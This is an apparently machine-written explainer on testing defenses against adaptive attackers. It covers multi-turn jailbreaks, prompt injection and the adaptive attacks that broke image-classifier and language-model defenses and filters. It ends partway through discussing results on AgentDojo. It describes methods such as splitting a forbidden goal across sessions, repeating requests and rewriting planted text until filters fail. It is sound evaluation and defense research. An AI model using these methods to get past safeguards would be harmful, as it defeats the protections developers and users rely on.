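# Why defenses against conversational manipulation must be tested against adaptive attackers

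## What an adaptive attacker is and what a defense claims

Conversational manipulation means getting a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to do something its developer or user forbade, through what people say to it over one or more turns. A turn is one message and its reply. Suppose a developer tells a tutoring chatbot to help pupils with their essays but never to write one. A pupil asks for an essay and is refused. The pupil then asks for an outline, then for an example of how each point might begin, then for help joining the pieces. Each of these later requests looks acceptable on its own, but by the tenth turn the pupil has an essay to hand in.

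In more serious cases, the forbidden thing is help with a weapon or the contents of somebody's mailbox, and developers have built many defenses against attempts to get these things. They usually report how often the attacks they tried succeeded against a new defense, say, 2% of the time. How much weight that figure deserves depends on how much the attackers knew about the defense and how hard they tried. People who want to get past a defense can study it first, and security researchers call those who do adaptive attackers.

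### Who manipulates, and over how many conversations

The pupil's trick is a jailbreak, in which the user manipulates the model to get content or help that the developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text where the model will read it while working for a user. If the tutoring chatbot can open web pages, the owner of a page might hide in it an instruction to recommend a particular paid course, and the pupil would be the victim. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker overrides, the designer's in a jailbreak or the user's in a prompt injection. Usage varies, though. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also describes "direct" prompt injection by the user, and calls the third-party kind "indirect".

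Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak. Under prompt injection, though, the user has asked for something legitimate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defense has not solved the problem if it stops the attack by dropping the user's task.

A pupil who gets nowhere in one conversation can also open another. An attempt is one complete try at a goal, whether a single message or a whole conversation. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes attacks that stay inside one dialogue from those in which the attacker runs several dialogues toward the same goal and applies lessons from one to the next. In another kind of attack, the attacker splits the goal into pieces, pursues each piece in an unconnected session and assembles the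 answers elsewhere. A defender has to link the sessions to detect this.

Plain repetition can work too. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each with identical wording. In their baseline run, without the repetition, a second language model acting as judge had found no successful answers. Over 100 repeats, it found at least one for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off the point, and picking the best of 100 answers allows 100 chances for a judging error. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing when the same request is repeated.

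### The main kinds of defense

The easiest defense to implement is to add instructions. A developer writes what the model should refuse into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. To defend against injections, the developer may also put markers around outside text or repeat the user's task after it. These defenses all depend on the model following instructions, and an attacker can write instructions too.

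Training on attacks changes the model itself. Developers collect or generate attacks, then train the model further on them until it refuses or ignores them. He and colleagues report that this approach best balances safety and usefulness among the four they compared (their list differs slightly from this one), but they also found that the protection depends on the styles of attack in the training data.

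Filters leave the model unchanged. A separate classifier, usually a smaller model, labels each incoming message or outgoing reply as safe or unsafe, and the system responds with a stock refusal if the label is unsafe.

A filter that checks one message at a time would have passed nearly everything the pupil wrote, so some defenses monitor the whole conversation. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built a monitor that condenses each turn and then classifies the whole dialogue. At the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced a filter on inputs with a classifier that checks each reply against the preceding conversation as the model produces it.

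### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that somebody fixed before the defense existed, or at least before seeing it. Stored lists of prompts are the usual example. For conversations there are stored transcripts, such as the 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks in the MHJ dataset, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designed or adjusted with knowledge of the finished defense, and its only limit is the threat model: the stated goals, knowledge and abilities of the attacker whom the defense should withstand. (Writing a good threat model for a conversation takes some rules of its own.)

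Stored transcripts have a weakness that stored single prompts lack. In the notation of Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, the model's reply at turn *t* is

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the attacker's message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything both sides have said so far. The fifth message in a transcript was somebody's response to the fourth reply of some older model. If a tester plays those messages to a newly defended model, its replies will probably diverge from the first turn on, and the fifth message then responds to something the model never said. A person would have changed course.

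Reacting to replies is only part of adapting. Many published attack programs rewrite their messages after each refusal but were tuned on earlier defenses. Carlini, Athalye et al. (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide that grew out of work on image classifiers, that such an attack, run at its default settings, may do badly against a new defense simply because nobody fitted it to that defense. They want the tester to work out why the defense stops existing attacks, then build an attack around the reason. He et al. require only that an adaptive attacker watch how the deployed system behaves and keep revising. Both kinds of attacker meet the definition, since replies reveal something about the defense, but the first is a much harder test. "Tested against adaptive attacks" can therefore describe very different amounts of effort.

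Attackers also differ in how much access they have. An attacker with white-box access can see the whole model and defense, including the model's internal numbers, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the probabilities the model gave to possible words or just the final text. A black-box attacker may still know how the defense works, for instance from the paper that introduced it. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the attacker knows the design and should keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a key.

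### The worst case

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test goals that the attacker achieves within a stated budget. The budget covers the turns, attempts, computing and human time the attacker may use. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The definition of the success rate should specify both the budget and the judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks under common budgets and judges, changing either one changed which attack performed best.

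Write $S(a, D)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $D$. An attack here is a whole procedure, free to proceed differently for each goal and to respond to what the model says. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, budget included. The defender moves first and fixes $D$. The attacker then looks at $D$ and picks the attack in $A$ that does best against it, so the number that describes the defense is

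$$S^*(D) = \max_{a \in A} S(a, D).$$

A static test uses one attack, $a_0$, that somebody chose earlier. If $a_0$ belongs to $A$, then

$$S(a_0, D) \le S^*(D),$$

and the test gives a lower bound on the worst case and no upper bound. Suppose that stored transcripts achieve 3 of 100 forbidden goals against the tutoring chatbot. Leaving aside sampling error and mistakes by the judge, the worst case is then at least 3%. It could be 3% or 95%.

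The order of moves matters because a defender who goes second can easily fit the defense to the attack. A filter that memorized the stored transcripts and blocked exact copies would have an attack success rate of 0% on those transcripts, but it would not stop an attacker who changed a word. Real defenses are rarely so crude, but developers who train a classifier on public attacks and then test it on similar public attacks are also fitting the defense to the test, to a lesser degree.

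Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) worked this out for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They compare the true adversarial risk, which takes the worst allowed change to each image, with the risk measured using one particular attacker, and call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. In ordinary machine learning, error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of error in use. Testing with one attacker instead biases the estimate downward, always in the defender's favor. A bigger test set does not correct this bias and only makes the estimate of $S(a_0, D)$ more precise. The detector by Hu and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.94 (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) on 14,038 conversations. That is a good estimate for similar conversations, but it does not limit what an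 attacker who knew the detector could do. Results can differ even between benchmarks. *SpecGuard* (2026), another conversation monitor, caught 97.6% of the attacks in one collection of dialogues and 90.7% in a second.

A low measured rate may therefore mean that the defense leaves few weaknesses, or that it leaves many the attack failed to find. The second case occurs in gradient masking, where a defense hides the signal an attack follows but leaves the weakness in place. For image classifiers, that signal is typically the gradient, which indicates how each small change to the input would affect the model's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine published image defenses relied on hiding the gradient.

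One measurement of the gap for language models comes from He and colleagues, who tested seven prompt-injection defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defense, they recorded the highest success rate of any static attack and of any adaptive attack. These averaged 21.7% and 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points. The selection of cases may explain part of the difference, because the static attacks were run on 420 cases but the adaptive ones, to reduce costs, only on a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable. The 41.8% is also a lower bound on what adaptive attacks could achieve on those cases, since it reflects only the best results from six search procedures.

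### One success against many failures

To claim that a defense is robust is to claim that $S^*(D)$ is no greater than some value $c$. The claim covers every attack in $A$, so a single attack with a higher success rate refutes it. If the claim is that nothing gets through, $c$ is zero and one achieved goal is enough to refute it. A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail. Athalye and colleagues describe this asymmetry as a difference in workload, since the attacker has to show one way past the defense and the defender has to show that there is none. Herley (2016) writes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that in computer security generally, "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse".

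Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack refutes a defense only if it falls within the stated threat model. An attack from outside that model may be instructive, but nobody claimed the defense would stop it. A refuting attack must also really succeed, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand instead of trusting an automatic judge.

Herley's argument also applies to critics of defenses. If they predict that somebody will eventually break a defense, no period without a break can prove them wrong, because the break may still come. NIST cites a theoretical result in the critics' favor, that if a model has any probability at all of an unwanted behavior, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A claim of robustness against an attacker with no limits therefore fails before testing starts. A threat model that limits the attacker's knowledge, time and computing makes the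 claim testable, because evidence can then bear on whether attackers within those limits can achieve more than a share $c$ of the goals.

Even with those limits, $A$ is far too large to search completely, so the evidence for a defense consists of serious attacks that failed, and it is only as strong as those attacks were. Random trials are weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an adversary searches for it deliberately. Static tests are more informative than random trials and take little effort. If old transcripts still work, the defense has failed and nobody needs to pay for experts. Static tests also measure how well the defense handles people who copy known attacks, a narrower question that matters to some operators. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every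 filter they tried, acknowledge that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers.

A footnote by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much the choice of attackers can matter. Anthropic had offered bounties to people who could defeat an intermediate version of its classifiers, and the participants sent 569,000 queries. No participant found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single strategy that drew answers to all the target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the bounty program did find such jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

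## How image-classifier defenses failed under adaptive attack

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make the classifier get the label wrong. Researchers have proposed many defenses against such pictures, and other researchers have then attacked those defenses with full knowledge of how they work. Pictures are easier to study than conversations because a tester can limit the attacker with a single number, the most that any pixel may change, and nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded, since the label is either right or wrong.

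Most of the experiments used MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small color images of ten kinds of objects. A few used ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

### Projected gradient descent

A common limit on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this limit $\varepsilon$ and often write it as 8/255, or 0.031. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so the limit allows up to $17^{3072}$ versions of each picture, far too many to try them all.

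The attacker therefore needs a direction to search in. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a classifier with parameters $\theta$ is about a picture $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ has one entry for each color value in the picture, and an entry is positive if slightly increasing that value would raise the loss. A computer calculates the gradient by working backward through the network from the output to the picture, a process called the backward pass.

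The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centerpiece of both their attack and their defense. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The attacker starts at a random point in the box and computes the gradient there. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every color value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then returns any value that has left the box to the nearest edge. Suppose a value was 100 in the original, the limit is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value climbs from 100 to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.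 The attacker repeats the gradient step and projection tens to thousands of times, and often restarts from other random points.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture depends on the gradient being informative, and in many later defenses it was not.

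Some evaluators instead set no limit on the size of the change. They search for the smallest change that fools the classifier and report its size, called the distortion, usually as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. With no limit, nearly every attack succeeds eventually, and a good defense forces the attacker to make large, visible changes. The two 2017 studies below report distortion.

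### Detectors and combinations of detectors

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, attacking each with up to three levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker did not know that a detector existed. At the middle level, the attacker knew the type of detector and how its developers had trained it, but not its parameters. At the highest level, the attacker knew everything about the detector.

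Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognize adversarial pictures of digits. They caught 98.5% and 98% of the pictures produced by a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks to evade the detectors too. For one detector, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label in addition to the ten digits and attacked the combined system, so any picture classified as the wrong digit had also passed the detector. The new attacks succeeded every time against both detectors. The average distortion needed rose from 2.05 without a defense to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other.

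Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits. The difference came from the images' black borders, which attacks tended to turn slightly grey. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

The detector that was hardest to defeat added randomness to the classifier and flagged pictures whose label kept changing. Carlini and Wagner first tried the attack that had beaten the others, and the detector still caught 60% of their pictures. A tester who stopped there could have reported a partial success for the defense. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the reason, and found that the detector's score varied too widely for their search to balance it against the other goals. They rewrote the loss as an average over several fixed copies of the randomized network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The defense did increase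 the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 fivefold, though people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner call this defense the only one of the ten that they did not break completely.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one, trying three combinations on random samples of 100 test pictures. One of them, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output on the original picture with its outputs on a version with fewer colors and on a smoothed version, and rejects the picture if the outputs differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling static attacks from ordinary pictures, but an adaptive attack got past it on every picture. On MNIST, the attack needed 23% more distortion than was needed to beat the color reduction alone, while on CIFAR-10 it needed less distortion than that defense alone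 required.

The second combination, a group of classifiers that each specialized in some of the classes, raised the distortion an attacker needed on MNIST by 81%. The third joined three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had broken and raised it by 60% on CIFAR-10, from 0.11 to 0.18. The changes to the pictures remained small in every case. In the last experiment, pictures made to fool either of two of the detectors also fooled the remaining one more than 90% of the time, while pictures made to fool that one fooled the other two about 20% of the time. This suggests that the detectors shared enough weaknesses to make the combination only slightly harder to beat than its parts.

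### How defenses hid the gradient, and how evaluators recovered it

By 2018, developers commonly tested defenses against strong iterative attacks such as PGD, and new defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues took nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, choosing those that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each one within the threat model its developers had stated and found, as mentioned earlier, that seven relied on hidden gradients. They describe three ways a defense can spoil the gradient, and a remedy for each.

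A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some step of the defense does not respond smoothly to its input. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is then zero even though a slightly larger change would alter the row. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture forward through the real defense, but in the backward pass they replaced the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Where a defense merely cleans the picture up, with a step $g$ that returns nearly the same picture, they could treat that step in the backward pass as if it did nothing:

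$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The result is slightly inaccurate at each step, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack was 50% in its developers' own test but 0% in this one.

Random gradients arise when the defense makes a random choice each time it runs. One of the nine resized each picture to a random size and added a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and border is a poor guide to the next. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the remedy is to draw many random versions $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the transformation and follow their mean gradient:

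$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The developers of this defense had tested it against an attack on a small, fixed group of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

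Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defenses pass the picture through a loop that gradually adjusts it to look more like a natural picture. A backward pass through the whole loop multiplies so many factors together that the result shrinks to almost nothing or grows without bound. Here the evaluator can change variables. Instead of searching over pictures $x$, the attacker writes $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$, choosing $h$ so that it only produces pictures that the loop would leave alone:

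$$g(h(z)) = h(z).$$

The loop then drops out of the calculation. Athalye and colleagues applied this reasoning to Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They showed that the generative model can itself produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defense would fail. The real version copies pictures imperfectly, which disrupted the attack. They then approximated the backward pass instead and succeeded 45% of the time, which they count as a partial break.

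The table gives the accuracy that remained after their attacks, meaning the share of pictures that the classifier still labeled correctly.

| Defense | Pictures | Limit on the change | How it spoiled the gradient | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | Shattered | 5% |
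| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 on average (root mean square) | Shattered and random | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per value | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 on average (root mean square) | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | Did not | 47% |
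| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per value | Did not | 15% |

The rows do not form a ranking because the pictures and limits differ. The detector's developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense, and it failed against an attacker who did not know of it. The table shows each method alone, though some developers also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training (described below). Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, not the 80% its developers had reported, and adversarial training alone kept more than that combination did.

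### When developers ran adaptive tests themselves

After these results, developers began attacking their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defense papers with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They chose these to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but reported on every one they picked. Most already had an adaptive test, although the paper describes two that had none and a third with no explicit one.

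All thirteen defenses did worse than their developers had reported. An ensemble of classifiers based on error-correcting codes fell from 57% accuracy to under 5%. A network with a deliberately jagged response, combined with adversarial training, fell from 50% to 0.16%. A statistical detector that had caught 71% of attacks caught none. Other defenses kept some accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, had kept about 57% in its developers' adaptive test and kept 44% in the new one, roughly what the underlying network achieved without the blending. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed to Tramèr and colleagues that the attacks worked.

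One frequent mistake was to reuse an attack unchanged after it had beaten an earlier defense. ME-Net drops random pixels from a picture and reconstructs the rest. Its developers knew that similar defenses had fallen when evaluators approximated the backward pass, so they used that technique and measured 35% accuracy, or 50% with adversarial training. But they had not dealt properly with the randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 random draws, accuracy fell to 15%, or 32% with adversarial training. The same network with ordinary adversarial training and no ME-Net keeps more than 40%. Because the borrowed attack had been adapted to the earlier defense, it was closer to a static attack when used against ME-Net.

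A borrowed attack can fail for the same reason that stored transcripts fail against a filter that memorized them. Carlini (2018) gives an example from cryptography in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which he later replaced with the fuller guide on evaluating robustness. A cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker breaks it by moving them back 13 places. If the designer then switches to 14 places, the old attack fails completely, but the new cipher is no safer.

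Other developers used a suitable attack but stopped it too early. One ensemble had kept 48% accuracy against PGD with ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Running the attack three times on each picture lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, run repeatedly on the pictures the ensemble still classified correctly, lowered it to 0%. Most of the original result had depended on how little computation the attackers used.

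#### Losses that do not measure success

Some attacks had a subtler flaw in the loss function they were designed to maximize. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can find the highest value and still fail, because the image with that value may not beat the defense.

They found this fault in the test of a defense that they had expected to survive. The defense uses one detector for each class. For a picture $x'$, detector $i$ gives a score $h_i(x')$, and the system chooses the class with the highest score. It rejects the picture if even that score is low. The developers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes,

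$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x').$$

Suppose that the true class is "cat", with a score of 5, and that "dog" has 3. A change that adds 4 to both scores raises this loss from 3 to 7, but "cat" still wins by 9 to 7. The attack has used up some of its permitted change and achieved nothing. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class $t$ and maximized

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x'),$$

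which is above zero exactly when the system chooses class $t$. Once it was, they pushed the score of $t$ higher so that the system would not reject the picture. They tried every wrong class in turn and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. On a second version of the defense, a similar correction took it from 30% to 11%.

Tramèr and colleagues usually used simpler attacks than the developers had. One team had attacked its own defense by trying to satisfy four conditions at once with a sum of four losses. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an ordinary adversarial picture and moved it gradually back toward the original until it passed both of the defense's checks. This attack reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defense detected none of the adversarial pictures.

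### What held up

Adversarial training survived the 2018 study. Mądry and colleagues train the classifier on the worst pictures that an attack can find, in place of the originals, and repeat this throughout training. In symbols, they look for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The method's developers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. For cascade adversarial training, a related method, they measured 15% against a reported 16%. The developers of both methods had run strong attacks before publishing, and neither method hid the gradient.

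A model that classifies fewer than half of the attacked pictures correctly is far from secure, but the figure was accurate, and others could build on it. Adversarial training is also only as good as the attack used to make the training pictures. When developers trained ME-Net on pictures from an attack that did not suit it, the model learned to withstand that attack but did worse than plain adversarial training against a better one.

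The protection also depends on how large a change the training allowed. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) notes that performance drops quickly for changes slightly larger than those the model saw. Training on larger changes is not always possible. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports failed attempts to train the MNIST model with a limit above 0.3, where the distortion becomes obvious. Athalye and colleagues add that training with a per-pixel limit gives only partial protection against attacks limited in other ways, and that researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet.

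Since 2020 many developers have reported results from AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defenses, uses it as the standard test. Such a tool prevents some of the mistakes above, such as running too few steps, and it makes results easier to compare. Tramèr and colleagues found four of their thirteen defenses among those that AutoAttack's developers had tested. In two of the four cases AutoAttack had only partly succeeded where their own attacks broke the defense completely. It also cannot run directly on many defenses that reject suspicious pictures. A good score on AutoAttack therefore shows that a defense resists AutoAttack, and its accuracy against attackers who study it may be lower. (How much of that study a machine could do is a question for the choice of attackers.)

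The gap can be large. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defense, feeds the classifier several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. It scored well on AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked like the target class, such as cat-like shapes for "cat", which counted in its favor because researchers had seen this before in models that really were robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its developers' code and attacked it on 100 test pictures from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

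| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a version that simply averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second adaptive attack worked better on each image lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues noticed that an unusual rule for combining the layers was masking the gradient. They created their attack images on a copy of the defense that used a plain average instead, then tested them on the real defense. All of the techniques already existed, but someone had to study this particular defense to work out which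 ones to use.

The first version of their report overstated its results because a programming error let the attack change pictures by up to ten times the permitted amount. One of the defense's developers found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program, which holds the attacker to the threat model as strictly as the defender.

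### Are tiny pixel changes an artificial threat?

Somebody who wants to fool a classifier has little reason to keep every pixel change below 8 on a scale of 255, since they could cover part of an object or use a different photograph. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* calls the choice of threat model in defenses of this kind "often arbitrary", and Mądry and colleagues themselves wanted future work to use fuller measures of how similar two pictures look. The limits in use also do not always match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense with a claimed accuracy of over 75% on MNIST against changes to 55 pixels, but they cite evidence that changing 25 can make people read a different digit.

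The objection weakens claims that a defense works more than claims that it fails. If a real attacker can do everything the threat model allows and more, the set of allowed attacks $A$ grows, and the worst case $S^*(D)$ stays the same or rises. A defense that fails against tiny changes will therefore also fail against an attacker who can make tiny or large ones. The 47% for adversarial training, however, applies only to changes within the stated limit. An attacker who can only put objects in front of a camera is a different case, because they cannot set individual pixels. Some threat remains even then, because earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that adversarial pictures can still fool a classifier after they are photographed.

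The percentages do not carry over to conversations, because a person can rephrase a request in any way, with no numerical limit on how far it departs from the "original" message. But conversational defenses may follow the same pattern of stopping the attacks their developers tried and failing against an attack designed specifically against them.

### Are white-box attackers unrealistic?

Most of these evaluators had full access to the defended model. Users of an online service see only its outputs, so the defenses might have protected real systems better than the re-evaluations suggest.

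*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested this on nine defenses, four of which Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked. The strongest attacker could not see the defended model's parameters, but had its training pictures and could query it for labels. The attacker trained a substitute model on those labels, attacked the substitute, and submitted the resulting pictures to the real defense. Mahmood and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy each defense added over an undefended network under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine added fewer than 25 points against every version of the attack. The same was true of seven defenses on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, though not all the same seven.

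The exceptions show that secrecy can help. The statistical detector that caught nothing in the white-box test added 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 against one of the strongest black-box attacks, but only 2.3 points on average on Fashion-MNIST. Buffer zones, a defense in which several classifiers must agree on the label, added 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 against the same attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues do not claim to have broken any of the nine defenses. Their threshold of 25 points is also hard to reach where the undefended network already resists most of an attack, so "seven of nine" sounds somewhat worse than it is. An attacker who holds all the training pictures also knows more than most outsiders would.

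Carlini and Wagner helped separate the effect of a defense from the effect of secrecy by testing attackers with limited knowledge. They gave the attacker half of the training data, used the other half for the defended model, and let the attacker practice on a substitute model. Against one of the trained detectors, this attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 2.26 for an attacker with full access. The same kind of attack needed a distortion of 5.1 on a network with no detector. Keeping the parameters secret therefore made the attack considerably harder, while adding the detector increased the required distortion by 4%.

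## How language-model defenses fared under the same test

When research moved from images to chatbots, most developers stopped running adaptive tests. They tried new defenses on stored prompts that had worked against older models, or ran a published attack program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. Their group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break many of the image defenses. In October 2025 the group reported adaptive attacks on twelve language-model defenses, work it presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

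### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) does office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. An automated attacker rewrote the planted text after seeing how the system reacted, using up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The table compares this attacker with the benchmark's fixed attack, a single template. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

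| Defense | Family | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | User tasks completed | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Instructions | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
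| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |
| MELON | Secret signal | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |

Two defenses based on instructions, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, made almost no difference. Spotlighting separates the user's text from outside text with markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request. Both draw attention to the user's task, which helps little when the planted text presents the attacker's task as part of it. RPO, a third defense of this kind, automatically searches for wording that makes the model refuse known jailbreaks. When Nasr and colleagues tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, two adaptive attacks succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. The same types of attack worked against models with and without defenses.

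MetaSecAlign was trained to ignore planted instructions, and its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. StruQ, which also trains a model to resist injections, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, usually because the model treated the attacker's text as instructions from the developer. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. The adaptive attack on it achieved 100% of the HarmBench goals. Nasr and colleagues attribute all three failures to training on ready-made attacks, whereas the adversarial training that worked for images kept searching for new ones.

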